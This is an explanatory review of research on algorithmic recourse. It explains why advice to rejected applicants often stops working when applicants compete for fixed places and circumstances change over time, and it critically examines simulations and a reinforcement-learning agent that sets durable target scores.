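where the bars mean the number of people in a group. In the PhD example, Cₜ has two members and one of them gets a place, so reliability is 1/2. ROSE's invalidation rate, by comparison, depends only on one applicant's own errors, while reliability depends on what everyone in the pool does.

Since there are only k places, reliability cannot exceed k/|Cₜ|. If 40 people meet the old threshold and there are 10 places, at least 30 will be rejected, however good each person's advice was.

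The formula leaves out applicants who tried to reach the threshold and fell short. An applicant who raises her score from 0.30 to 0.50 when the threshold is 0.51 doesn't count as a failure, because she is not in Cₜ. Advice that is almost impossible to follow could still have perfect reliability. Ceccon and colleagues therefore pair the measure with recourse feasibility.

Apart from ties, the threshold stays the same only if the number of people who meet it in the next round, including newcomers, equals the number of places. If more people meet it, it tends to rise, and if fewer do, it falls. The advice does not keep these numbers equal, because each recommendation is made as if the last threshold will still apply.

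### How the simulated applicants respond

Fonseca and colleagues vary two aspects of applicants' behaviour. The first is how closely applicants follow the advice. Under exact change, an applicant either moves to the recommended profile or stays as she was. Under partial change, her score moves by a random amount, so she may fall short of the threshold or overshoot it.

The second is what makes people willing to act. With constant effort, each person's willingness has nothing to do with how far she has to go. With distance-dependent effort, it is

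l = 1 / (threshold − current score).

Someone 0.05 below the threshold has a willingness of 20, and someone 0.5 below it has a willingness of 2. These numbers can't be probabilities, but they make people who narrowly missed out far more likely to act.

A further setting, g, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how easy it is for everyone to act on recommendations. In the exact-change model it is simply the probability that a refused applicant follows the advice. (The paper defines a higher g as easier, but its summary of the results once describes it as harder. The definition fits the reported results.)

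These choices give four combinations. Fonseca and colleagues report three of them, because exact change with distance-dependent effort added nothing new.

### A steady threshold with little chance of acceptance

Under exact change with constant effort, the threshold hardly moved in nearly all settings, but reliability still fell over time. It was close to zero when g was about 0.5 or higher and at least nine newcomers arrived per round.

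In a rough calculation, 90 refused applicants receive advice after the first round. If g is 0.5, about 45 of them move exactly to the threshold. Even if no newcomer beats them, only ten can get places, so reliability is at most 10/45, or 22%. The other 35 are still at the threshold in the next round, when more people join them. The threshold doesn't move because many people have exactly that score, and most of them are waiting for a place.

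A stable threshold is therefore not enough to make advice reliable. It also matters how many people are tied at it.

### Thresholds that move

Partial change spreads applicants out, so fewer tie. With constant effort, the threshold always fell when eight or nine newcomers arrived for ten places. Reliability was higher overall than under exact change but varied widely from round to round, so an applicant could do the same work and succeed or fail depending on when she reapplied.

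With partial change and distance-dependent effort, both the threshold and reliability were usually less volatile. Reliability was lower than with constant effort, probably because people who needed only a small improvement to pass were the most likely to act. It also fell as g rose, because the advice became easier to follow and more people followed it while the number of places stayed the same.

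Reliability generally fell as newcomers began to outnumber places, but in this last model it was lower when there were fewer newcomers. Fonseca and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They conclude that the threshold rarely stays stable, though this fits the partial-change models better than the exact one. When the threshold rises, some people reach the score they were given and are still refused, which breaks the promise implied by the advice. When it falls, some people improve more than they needed to, which is a less visible problem. Suppose one of the refused PhD applicants raises her score from 0.46 to 0.51, while the other stays at 0.45. If the two newcomers score only 0.40 and 0.30, both reapplicants get in, but she would have got in with 0.46.

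Reliability doesn't measure this. When the threshold falls, everyone who met the old threshold is above the new one, so reliability is 100% by definition. Her effort wasn't wasted, though, if it also made her a better researcher.

### What an institution could tell applicants

Fonseca and colleagues suggest that banks and universities use such simulations to attach a probability to their advice. For example, an institution could tell an applicant that making certain changes by a certain date would give her a 60% chance of acceptance. This would be more honest than implying that she will get in. Institutions can often measure the inputs, such as how many people reapply and how much they improve. They could also change the number of places if that would keep the threshold steady.

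However, if a university tells refused applicants that they have an 80% chance of admission, more of them may try again, which would lower the true chance. The estimate would have to allow for this reaction, which the simulation doesn't model.

The simulation also simplifies behaviour in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. Ceccon and colleagues point out that it assumes nobody gives up, every feature is equally hard to change, and everyone reapplies in the very next round. In reality, some people would leave and make room for others. Yet when Ceccon and colleagues added dropouts, delays and differences in difficulty to their own simulation, advice aimed at the last threshold still had a reliability of only about 0.4. They then trained an agent to choose better targets, as later sections describe. The original team reused its framework in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the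 Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) to compare how much effort and time different groups need to get accepted.

Jabbari found something similar in 2026 using four real datasets on income and credit, plus two synthetic ones. Telling every rejected applicant who could reach the original threshold to do so required effort from them but barely raised their acceptance rate above what it would have been if nobody had acted.

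This supports the general point, but the set-up makes the result almost inevitable. In Jabbari's model, the people accepted at first stay in the competition, and there are just enough places for all of them. Someone who only reaches the original threshold can at best tie with the weakest of them. That may suit a grant that people must win again every year, but it describes loans poorly, because a borrower who has her money doesn't compete for the next loan. Fonseca and colleagues remove accepted people from the pool, so the low reliability they report doesn't depend on this assumption.

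### When the world changes by itself

Advice can also stop working when there are no competitors. An applicant may need two years to save a deposit, and by then inflation may have reduced the value of her income. Giovanni De Toni, Stefano Teso and colleagues, who also worked on PEAR, study this problem in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (FAccT 2025). They let people's features change over time and, in most of their analysis, keep the decision model fixed.

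In the model, an action that takes τ time steps has its full effect at the end. A degree, for example, counts from graduation, not enrolment. A change that is large enough when chosen at time t may therefore no longer be large enough at time t + τ.

A simplified version of the paper's example has one feature, which must be at least 0 for acceptance. In each period, half of the previous value carries over, and a worsening economy lowers the value by 0.1 in the first period, 0.2 in the second and so on. An applicant starts at −0.2, so a one-shot method recommends a gain of 0.2. Without any action, her value would be −0.20 after one period, −0.30 after two, −0.45 after three and −0.63 after four. The recommended gain is therefore just enough if she achieves it within one period, but too small if it takes her two.

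A safety margin gives her only limited extra time. If the bank tells her to gain 0.4, she can take two periods, but not three. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. Giving her new advice when the old advice expires may not help either, because the new advice also takes time to carry out.

Their other formal results distinguish two kinds of causal advice:

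- Advice tailored to one individual requires knowing how the unmeasured influences on her life will turn out. Unless the future contains no randomness at all, nobody can work this out from her present profile, so such advice cannot be guaranteed to be optimal.
- Advice based on averages for similar people stays optimal if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and variability don't change over time. If there is a trend, the best advice can depend on when she receives it and how long she takes.

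The first result applies even when the causal model is known and there is no trend. In simulations of this favourable case, tailored advice became less valid as randomness increased.

For the second kind of advice, they propose T-SAR, an algorithm that uses past data to forecast a range of situations the applicant might be in at time t + τ, then looks for a change that works across that range. The algorithm replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the expected trend.

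### Forecasts and safety margins

De Toni and colleagues tested T-SAR on Adult Income, COMPAS and a loan dataset. They added artificial trends and seasonal swings, learned approximate causal relationships from the first 50 time steps, and checked how much of the advice would work later. The table compares T-SAR with fixed-margin advice for similar people, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Method | Valid at step 50 (%) | Valid at step 60 (%) | Valid at step 100 (%) |
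|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Small margin | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| | Large margin | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| | T-SAR | 98 | 95 | 96 |
| COMPAS | Small margin | 100 | 94 | 87 |
| | Large margin | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| | T-SAR | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Loan | Small margin | 92 | 54 | 15 |
| | Large margin | 78 | 60 | 39 |
| | T-SAR | 82 | 89 | 72 |

Forecasting helped most on the loan data. Applicants could change their income and savings, and only income had a trend. T-SAR recommended changes to income, which offset the trend, while the other methods left income out of their recommendations. On Adult Income, the small margin was already enough.

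T-SAR averaged 72% on the loan data, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was 41 percentage points, close to the maximum possible with that average. Most runs must have been near 100% and a few near zero. An applicant could not tell which kind of forecast she had received. On COMPAS, T-SAR underestimated the trend and did worse than the small margin, but it outperformed the other methods when the researchers gave it a perfect forecast.

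The larger margin often made results worse from the start. On Adult Income, it worked for only about half of the applicants at any time, so asking applicants to do more does not necessarily make the advice safer.

The researchers added these trends themselves because suitable records of people reapplying over several years are hard to obtain. Banks have such records but rarely share them. The experiments show that a forecast can help if the trend is roughly predictable, but they don't test how predictable real applicants' circumstances are.

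A forecast based on past trends also wouldn't solve the problem in the PhD example, because the threshold rose partly because of the advice itself. The university would need to predict how people would respond to each target it might set.

### A target that allows for the response

Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Threshold Recourse for Dynamic Allocations*, work through this problem for a small college with two places a year. Six new people apply each year, always with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. In the first year, the college admits the top two with a threshold of 0.6. The other four can reapply once, and the college gives them all the same target score.

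Each applicant values a place at 1, and raising a score takes effort equal to twice the increase. Applicants try only if the effort is less than 1. Suppose the college sets the target at 0.75, well above the old threshold. Reaching it would take the four rejected applicants 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 units of effort, so the first three try. All three reach 0.75, but a new applicant with a score of 0.8 takes one of the two places. The college treats equal scores equally and can't give all three the one remaining place, so it admits none of them.

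At two higher targets, everyone who tries does get in. At 0.81, only two people find the effort worthwhile, and both get in ahead of the best newcomer. At 0.9, only one tries, and she gets in along with that newcomer.

The college and the applicants prefer different targets. The admitted students' scores add up to 1.70 with a target of 0.9 and 1.62 with a target of 0.81, so the college would choose 0.9. The refused applicants would choose 0.81, because their combined gain after costs is 0.56, compared with 0.20 at 0.9. Segal and colleagues conclude that requiring valid advice at minimum cost isn't enough. Someone also has to decide whose benefit the target should serve. If scores have no upper limit, a college could even guarantee valid advice by setting a target so high that nobody attempts it.

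A further difficulty appears the following year. If the college sets the target at 0.81, the newcomers with 0.8 and 0.7 miss out and need advice themselves. They are already close to any reasonable target, so four people would reach 0.81 if the college used it again. The lowest target that would work is now 1.0, high enough to discourage the applicant with 0.5. The college can calculate this only because it knows next year's newcomers and everyone's costs exactly. A real college would have to learn from experience how people respond.

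## The durable-recourse agent: what it sees and how applicants respond

Ceccon and colleagues train their agent in a simulation, where it learns how a pool of applicants responds to its advice. They extend the earlier simulation of competing applicants by adding people who give up, changes that fail and late reapplications. Because the agent learns only from simulated applicants, its advice will suit real ones only if they behave similarly.

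### One round of applications

In the main experiments, 20 people apply in the first round and ten newcomers arrive in each later one. There are nine places per round. Each applicant has ten features with values from 0 to 1. A round works as follows:

1. The decision model scores everyone who has applied.
2. The nine people with the highest scores get places and leave for good. The threshold is whatever score lets in exactly nine.
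3. The agent gives each refused applicant a recommended profile, which is meant to get her accepted if she reapplies within the next T rounds.
4. Some of the refused applicants give up and never return.
5. The others try to make the recommended changes, each of which succeeds or fails.
6. Some of them reapply in the next round, alongside the newcomers, while others wait.

The decision model is a logistic regression trained on 10,000 synthetic past applicants. Whether a past applicant was accepted depends on a weighted sum of their features plus noise representing inconsistent human judgement. This makes the scores more meaningful than in the earlier simulation, where the training labels were random. But new applicants still have no real outcomes, such as finishing a degree, so this simulation can't test whether applicants actually improve either.

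The agent also can't change how many people succeed. Over an episode of 100 rounds, about 1,010 people enter and 900 get places, whatever it recommends. Its advice affects who gets the places, how much work people do to get them, and how many leave without one.

### What the agent can observe

Suppose T is 5 and, of the 11 people refused in the first round, two give up and nine try to change. Four of the nine reapply in the second round, joining ten newcomers for a total of 14 applicants. The other five are still working on their profiles.

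The agent receives the features and identifiers of the 14 applicants. The identifiers show that seven people from the first round are missing, but not that two of them have left or how far the other five have progressed toward their targets. Those five are future competitors, and if they all reach their targets and reapply together, the threshold will probably rise.

Ceccon and colleagues describe this as a POMDP:

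- The state sₜ contains the features and identifiers of everyone in the system, including those who are not applying in this round.
- The observation oₜ contains only the features and identifiers of current applicants.
- The action aₜ is a matrix of recommended features, with one row for each refused applicant.
- The transition P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) removes the people who got places, applies the others' responses to the advice, and forms the next round's applicants from newcomers and people who reapply.

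The action in the first round consists of 11 × 10 = 110 numbers, and its size changes with the number of refusals. The researchers reduce this to a choice of one target score, as the next section explains.

### The chance of making a change

In an example from the paper, a rejected PhD applicant could either publish a first-author paper at a top conference or improve both her English and her test score. The second option changes more features but may still be easier. The simulation therefore gives each feature i its own difficulty dᵢ. Five of the ten features have difficulties between 0.10 and 0.29, and the other five between 0.78 and 0.91.

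For a change from x to x′, the simulation first calculates what the paper calls attainability:

a = 1 / (|x′ − x| · x′) − 1.

The probability of success is then

p = 1 − exp(−β · a / dᵢ).

A higher β makes every change easier, even though Ceccon and colleagues call this parameter the difficulty of the setting. They use values of 0.05 and 0.01.

Moving a feature from 0.4 to 0.6 is a change of 0.2 with a target of 0.6, so its attainability is 1/0.12 − 1 = 7.33. With β = 0.05 and a difficulty of 0.15, the chance of success is 1 − exp(−0.05 × 7.33 / 0.15), or about 91%. The table compares this with changes of the same size elsewhere on the scale.

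| Change | β = 0.05, difficulty 0.15 | β = 0.05, difficulty 0.85 | β = 0.01, difficulty 0.15 | β = 0.01, difficulty 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 99% | 60% | 65% | 17% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 91% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 74% | 21% | 23% | 5% |

With β = 0.01, easy features are about as hard to change as difficult ones are with β = 0.05. The last row reflects the researchers' view that extreme values are hard to reach even from nearby.

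The formula works only if higher values are better. As the target x′ approaches zero, attainability goes to infinity and success becomes certain, however far the applicant has to go. If a feature were debt, the formula would treat paying off all of it as certain to succeed, even when paying off half might fail. This doesn't affect the synthetic data, where every feature raises the score, but a lender using the formula would have to reverse the scale for debt.

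An applicant is less likely to achieve every change when a recommendation involves several features. If she needs to move two features from 0.4 to 0.6, one with a difficulty of 0.15 and the other 0.85, her chance of achieving both with β = 0.05 is 0.91 × 0.35, or 32%, provided the outcomes are independent.

### Giving up and reapplying

An applicant is more likely to give up if she is far below her target score or has reapplied many times. The probability is

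p_dropout = 1 − exp(−(ρb + χq + ωbq)),

where b is the gap between her score and the target, or zero if she has reached it, and q is how many times she has reapplied. The constants ρ, χ and ω set the effects of the gap, the reapplications and their combination. The paper doesn't report their values.

With invented values of ρ = 1, χ = 0.1 and ω = 0.5, someone 0.2 below her target after her first application has an 18% chance of giving up. If she reapplies twice and the gap stays the same, the chance rises to 45%. If the agent had set the target 0.1 higher at the start, her chance of giving up after the first application would have been 26%. The agent can therefore raise the target to make more people leave, which reduces competition in later rounds.

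Discouragement here depends on the gap in scores but not on how hard it is to close. Two applicants who face the same gap and have reapplied equally often are equally likely to give up, even if one could reach the target by changing an easy feature and the other would have to change a hard one. The same is true if one applicant reached her previous target and was refused anyway while the other never tried to change, though the first has much more reason to distrust the next recommendation.

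Those who stay decide in each round whether to reapply. Let u be the number of rounds since an applicant's last application, divided by T. Her probability of reapplying is

p_reapply = (1 − u) · exp(−νb) + u,

where ν determines how much a remaining gap puts her off. The exponential term represents self-confidence, and u represents urgency. If T = 5 and the exponential term is 0.5, she has a 60% chance of reapplying after one round, 70% after two, 80% after three and 90% after four. After five rounds, she is certain to reapply, even if she has made no progress.

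At T = 1, u is already 1 in the next round, so everyone who hasn't given up reapplies immediately. The same is true at any T for people who reach their target, because b is then zero and the exponential term is 1, so only people still short of their target wait.

The paper leaves unclear whether applicants keep trying to reach their targets while they wait to reapply. This makes a large difference, because a change with a 35% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If applicants try only once, those who reach their targets all do so in the first round and reapply straight away, so a longer validity period would never help them.

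### Adding the past to the observation

To compensate for what the agent can't observe, Ceccon and colleagues add information about everyone refused in the previous T rounds. For each person, the agent receives:

- her features when she last applied
- her identifier
- the round in which she last applied
- how many times she has applied
- the most recent recommendation she received.

They write that this makes the environment "fully Markovian" for the agent. Strictly speaking, part of the state is still hidden. Two pools could have identical histories even though the applicant missing from one has left for good and the applicant missing from the other is about to return.

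The history does, however, seem to contain everything needed to estimate the hidden part. Suppose an applicant had a 20% chance of giving up after her refusal, and she reapplies with the probabilities above if she stayed. The chance that she stayed but failed to reapply in either of the next two rounds is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has left is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.096) ≈ 0.68.

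After a third round without her, it rises to 91%. The agent doesn't calculate these figures explicitly, but a network could learn to act on the same information. Older records wouldn't improve the estimate, because the simulated applicant's behaviour depends only on what is in the list. The history also goes back far enough, since anyone absent for more than T rounds must have left.

So the claim is right in a weaker sense. The agent's next observation may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current observation, the history and the action. The history is also needed for the reward, which depends on whether people who carried out earlier advice got places. At T = 1, the agent has little to estimate because everyone still in the system is applying.

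This would not hold if applicants differed in ways the agent can't observe. Someone who waited four rounds before her previous application may well be slow again, but the history contains only the date of her latest application. It would also fail if the quality of newcomers drifted over time, because the agent has no record of people accepted on their first attempt and so might not notice the trend.

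Even if the history contains enough information, the network has to be able to use it. The number of people in the history changes every round, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers turn the history into an input for the network. If they shorten or average it, they could lose some of the information.

### How long should advice last?

The case for a validity period comes from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), who argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that recourse matters because it lets people make long-term plans and trust the institutions those plans depend on. Someone might take a course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save her wages for a holiday. It makes no sense to start the course if the certificate may be worthless by the time she has it.

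They also describe a student who spends a year raising her grades to a department's cut-off, but by then demand has pushed the cut-off higher. The refusal letter they suggest gives the applicant a deadline for making the recommended changes. It also includes instructions for appealing if she already fits the recommended profile, since the institution's data may be wrong.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that advice should either be permanent or come with an expiry date, and they choose an expiry date. They suggest setting T from expert knowledge of how long important changes take, or from records of how long past applicants waited before reapplying. They consider keeping advice valid a stronger duty than making it last long, because giving invalid advice breaks a promise.

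The paper says its recommendations "come with guarantees of validity", but nothing in the simulation enforces those guarantees. The nine highest scorers get the places, even if that means refusing someone who reached her target before the expiry date. The agent earns a higher reward when such refusals are rare. To give a real guarantee, a university would have to reserve places or admit extra people when its forecast was wrong.

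T also doesn't account for how long different changes take. A test score might improve in a few months, while a master's degree might take two years. In the simulation, however, every successful change is finished by the next round in which the applicant could reapply, unless she is retrying it. T-SAR, the forecasting method from the previous section, comes closer to handling this because it gives actions their own durations.

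### What studies of reapplicants show

The formulas for giving up and reapplying cite a study of medical school applicants by Douglas Grbic and Lindsay Roskovensky. *Men more likely to reapply to medical schools, study finds* (Krupa, 2012) reports that the study covered first-time applicants who were rejected in 2009 and could reapply in 2010.

The study supports the idea that people with low scores are more likely to leave. Applicants with at least 33 points on the admission test were five times as likely to reapply as those with 23 or fewer. But the study covers only one reapplication, a year later, so it provides no evidence about repeated failure or growing urgency, and therefore none for the values of χ, ω and the urgency term.

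It also found that people with less debt were more likely to reapply to medicine, while people over 23 and those who had considered another health profession or a science degree were less likely to. The simulated applicants have no debts, ages or alternatives, and one institution offers all the places.

Real applicants may also give up more often. *Applicants to medical school* (2018) reports that only 665 (17%) of the 4,007 people refused by undergraduate medical schools in Australia's largest state in 2013 chose to reapply. In the American data, 14,389 first-time applicants had been refused, and the researchers analysed 3,326 reapplicants. If those were all of the reapplicants, 23% of those refused tried again.

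The dropout rate strongly affects how many people the agent can advise. In the simulation, one more person arrives each round than gets a place, so once the pool has settled, an average of one person per round must give up. If refused applicants have a 10% chance of giving up, there must be about ten refusals per round, and about nine of those people will reapply. At the Australian rate of 83%, there would be only about 1.2 refusals per round and one reapplicant every five rounds, so the agent would have almost nobody to advise. The paper doesn't report its dropout constants, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the one in which the agent learned.

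Competition among reapplicants can still matter in practice. The calculation gives so few of them because the simulation has only one more newcomer per round than it has places. Krupa reports that American medical schools refused 53% of 38,402 applicants in 2009. With that many refusals, even a low rate of return can produce many reapplicants. Reapplicants make up more than a quarter of applicants to American medical schools, according to *Postapplication Advisement for U.S. Medical School Reapplicants* (Ballejos, Schmitt and colleagues, 2019), which describes one school's programme for advising people it has refused.

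### Do people follow the advice they get?

The simulated applicants who stay all try to reach the exact profile the agent recommends. An experiment in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) partly supports this assumption. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship, and chose up to four courses for each student over three semesters. They were paid a bonus if the student would be accepted, and a larger one if she would be ready sooner, because she risked eviction.

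Some rejected students received a counterfactual, which gave the skill levels that would have got them accepted. Others received reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. The algorithm that produced the counterfactuals didn't take into account when each course was available.

Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when this delayed the student. When the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, successful plans based on counterfactuals took an average of 2.90 semesters, compared with 2.47 for plans based on reason codes, although a two-semester plan was always possible. The two kinds of explanation led to acceptance about equally often, at 78.5% and 77.2%. Every counterfactual would have worked if followed exactly, so participants who were given one and failed must have departed from it.

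This suggests a weakness in giving each applicant a single recommended profile. The agent can learn that a feature is hard to change on average, but not that a particular person's course is unavailable until summer. Some participants who were given reason codes found quicker routes, but applicants in the simulation never look for another way to reach the same target score. A university could perhaps tell people the score they need and explain what affects it, though the agent would then have to predict which routes they would choose.

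Offering a choice of profiles only partly helped. When Upadhyay and colleagues gave participants two counterfactuals, 88.1% of applications succeeded, compared with 72.3% for reason codes. But when neither counterfactual suited the timetable, participants still mostly followed one of them, and their successful plans took 2.95 semesters, compared with 2.36 for reason codes.

The participants had not been refused anything themselves, they couldn't give up, and every course they chose was certain to raise the student's skill. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people use recommendations, not about how many would carry them out. Budde and colleagues summarise other user studies, which found that people are especially sensitive to whether they can carry out the recommended actions. In the simulation, whether an applicant gives up depends on the score gap, and she may stay to attempt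 a change she has almost no chance of making.

### Independent features and untested extensions

The simulation draws each of the ten features independently, and changing one has no effect on the others. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) identifies this kind of assumption as a significant problem for recourse methods. Advice that ignores how features affect one another could require more effort than necessary.

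The agent could also recommend changes that are impossible to make together. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that a person could take out loans and study for a master's degree, or work overtime and pay off debt, but might not manage both. The simulation would assign each change its own chance of success and not account for the conflict. They also note that advice from different institutions can conflict. A research university may tell a job candidate to publish more, while a teaching college tells her to stop publishing and gain more teaching experience.

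Ceccon and colleagues built a second version of the simulation from German Credit to make the starting profiles more realistic. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so they generated additional ones that preserve the correlations between features. For features with categories, they set a separate difficulty d for each possible switch and used

p = (1 − d)^(1/β_cat),

where β_cat is a second ease parameter, set to 1. A switch with a difficulty of 0.7 therefore succeeds 30% of the time. They chose the difficulties themselves, for instance by assuming that changing a loan's purpose is easier than changing one's savings or employment. FASTAR's designers didn't allow its purpose to change at all. The dataset contains no information about how people respond to advice, so the behaviour of these applicants is as hypothetical as before.

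The paper also proposes several untested extensions. One would give applicants different levels of urgency and self-confidence. Others would occasionally change the distribution of newcomers' features or retrain the decision model on slightly different data. Each would test whether the agent can cope when the future is harder to predict from the past.

Two more proposals concern applicants who don't follow the advice. In one, an applicant has a small chance, such as 5%, of distrusting the advice and reapplying unchanged. In the other, there is a 3% chance that all the refused applicants who stay agree to ignore the advice, to avoid intensifying the competition. This could make sense for them because the number of places is the same however hard they work. But each would have a reason to break the agreement, since improving while the others waited would give them a better chance of getting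 in.

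## The durable-recourse agent: rewards, training and results

Ceccon and colleagues split the agent into two policies so that it doesn't have to learn every recommended feature value at once. The target policy, which they call the predictor, observes the applicant pool and picks one target score for everyone refused in that round. The recommender then determines which features each person should change to reach that score.

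If the target is 0.60, for example, the recommender might recommend that someone with a score of 0.55 improve one easy feature and that someone with 0.40 improve three features. The target policy only has to learn one number per round. Standard recourse methods have the same two parts, but their target is always the most recent threshold, so they only choose which features to change.

Ceccon and colleagues train the recommender first, then hold it fixed while they train the target policy. Whether a target is good depends on how many people can reach it, which depends on the changes the recommender suggests. A different recommender therefore requires a new target policy, so they train one for each recommender they compare.

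### Training the recommender

The recommender learns in a simpler simulation with one applicant and no competitors. Each episode starts with a random target score above the applicant's own. The recommender proposes a profile, the applicant attempts each change, and she reapplies at the next step with whatever she has achieved. The episode ends when she reaches the target or after ten steps.

The reward depends on how far the recommended profile's score is from the target and on how much the change costs:

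e = |M(x′) − g|

ĉ = Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| · d̂ᵢ

Here M(x′) is the decision model's score for the recommended profile, g is the target, and d̂ᵢ is the agent's estimate of how hard feature i is to change. With the settings from the experiments, the reward is

r = −10ĉ, if e ≤ 0.01;

r = −10ĉ − 300(e − 0.01), otherwise.

A recommendation that misses the target by 0.02 loses 3 points for the error, while the trained recommender's average cost of 0.059 subtracts only 0.6 points. Accuracy therefore comes first, and cost matters mainly when comparing recommendations that hit the target.

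Training has two phases. For the first 3,000 episodes, the reward depends only on the error, because the difficulty estimates are still unreliable. The reward then also includes the cost term for another 20,000 episodes.

The cost formula leaves out part of what makes a change likely to succeed, but repeated attempts make up for some of this. Suppose an applicant has a value of 0.4 on each of two features, which both have a difficulty of 0.15 and count equally in the decision model. She can raise one to 0.8 or both to 0.6. Either way, the cost is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. But with the ease parameter β at 0.05, the large change succeeds 51% of the time, and each of the smaller ones succeeds 91% of the time.

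A one-shot solver that minimises this cost would treat the two plans as equally good. In the training episodes, the applicant has to keep trying until she reaches the target, and each failed change adds its cost again. Without discounting or the ten-step limit, the expected total cost is 0.06/0.51 ≈ 0.12 for the large change and 2 × 0.03/0.91 ≈ 0.07 for the two small ones. The recommender can therefore learn to prefer the smaller changes, even though the formula for a single step does not favour them.

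### Estimating how hard each feature is to change

The agent starts by assuming that every feature has a difficulty of 0.5. After each attempt it observes whether the applicant succeeded and updates its estimate:

new d̂ᵢ = d̂ᵢ + ηᵢ · (pᵢ − yᵢ) · aᵢ,

where pᵢ is the success probability it predicted, yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and aᵢ is the attainability of the change. The learning rate ηᵢ starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.05/(1 + V) after V updates. Estimates always stay between 0 and 1.

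For a move from 0.4 to 0.6, attainability is 7.33, and with β = 0.05 the agent initially predicts a 52% chance of success. The estimated difficulty falls from 0.50 to 0.32 if the applicant succeeds and rises to 0.69 if she fails. Later attempts change the estimate less and less.

By the end of training, the errors in the ten estimates added up to about 0.03, or an average of 0.003 per feature. This is very accurate, but the task was easier than a real institution's would be, because Ceccon and colleagues gave the agent the exact formula that links difficulty to success, including the value of β. They point out that the agent could learn β together with the difficulties, since β only scales them. But the agent couldn't correct a formula with the wrong form. For instance, if the chance of finishing a degree depended mainly on an applicant's savings, no single difficulty for "education" would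 describe it.

The agent also received the result of every attempt, but a university would learn the results only for people who reapply. If those who fail are less likely to reapply, the university will underestimate how difficult hard changes are.

Using its difficulty estimates, the recommender found routes to a target with much lower costs than those from three existing methods. Its average cost, calculated with the true difficulties, was 0.059, compared with 0.27 for Wachter's method, 0.30 for Ustun's and 0.36 for DiCE. Ustun's method, which uses integer programming to find the smallest change for a linear model, hit the target almost exactly, whereas the trained recommender was off by 0.002 on average.

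The comparison is better evidence of the value of knowing the difficulties than of the value of reinforcement learning, because Ustun's method minimised the size of the changes without weighting them by difficulty. Since the decision model is a logistic regression, an ordinary solver with the same difficulty estimates could also have found the easiest change for a single attempt. The learned recommender's advantages would be that it can plan for failed attempts and also works with nonlinear decision models.

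### Reliability, feasibility and equal targets

Ceccon and colleagues want the agent to give advice that works, that people can carry out, and that sets similar targets for everyone. Like Fonseca and colleagues, they use recourse reliability to measure whether the advice works, but they count everyone who completed their recommendation and reapplied within T rounds rather than one round.

To keep the agent from setting targets that almost nobody can reach, they add recourse feasibility:

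RFₜ = |Sₜ| / |Lₜ|.

Sₜ contains the people who reapply in round t after making the recommended changes. Lₜ contains everyone whose latest application was refused in one of the previous T rounds. Anyone who waits, gives up or fails to make the changes is in Lₜ but not in Sₜ, which lowers feasibility. This gives the agent an incentive not to drive competitors away with discouraging targets.

The third measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures inequality between the scores that refused applicants would have if they followed their recommendations perfectly:

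Gini = Σᵢⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ gᵢ),

where n is the number of refused applicants and gᵢ is the score of the profile recommended to applicant i. If the agent tells one of two applicants to reach 0.60 and the other 0.70, the index is 0.2/5.2, or about 0.04. If both must reach 0.60, it is zero.

The general formulation includes the Gini index in the reward, but the reward that trains the target policy omits it. The target policy picks one score for the whole round, so it cannot treat applicants differently. Any remaining inequality comes from the recommender missing the target by different amounts for different people, which the error term in the recommender's own reward already penalises. In the tests, the full agent's index was 0.003, compared with 0.013 for DiCE, the least accurate method, when paired with a learned target.

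### What the weights decide

In each round, the target policy receives

R = α(1 + 0.9 log RR) + τ(1 + 0.9 log RF),

where RR is reliability, RF is feasibility, and α and τ are positive weights chosen by the designer. The logarithms make very low values of either measure expensive. They also make the reward undefined if nobody completes her advice, so the software presumably uses some minimum value, which the paper doesn't give.

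The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm either. Natural logarithms fit its training curves, in which an agent with α = 7 and τ = 5 levelled off at a total of about 600 over 100 rounds, or 6 per round.

The table compares two invented outcomes for 100 refused applicants under a one-round validity period. Cautious advice has a reliability of 0.95 and a feasibility of 0.30, compared with 0.40 and 0.78 for easy advice.

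| | Cautious advice | Easy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the advice and reapply | 30 | 78 |
| Of these, accepted | 28 or 29 | 31 |
| Of these, refused again | 1 or 2 | 47 |
| Reward with α = 7, τ = 5 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Reward with α = 5, τ = 7 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

With the first pair of weights, the agent gets a higher reward for cautious advice, mostly because low reliability sharply reduces the reward for easy advice. The easy advice scores only 7 × (1 + 0.9 ln 0.40) ≈ 1.2, compared with 6.7 for the cautious advice. If the weights are swapped, the easy advice gets the higher reward.

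About the same number of people complete the advice and are then accepted under either agent. The choice is between protecting those who do the work from a second refusal and giving more people a target they can reach, even though most of them will then be refused. The designer makes this choice when setting the weights in the reward. An applicant who can only manage a modest improvement might prefer the second agent, and one who would have to give up her job to study would probably prefer the first.

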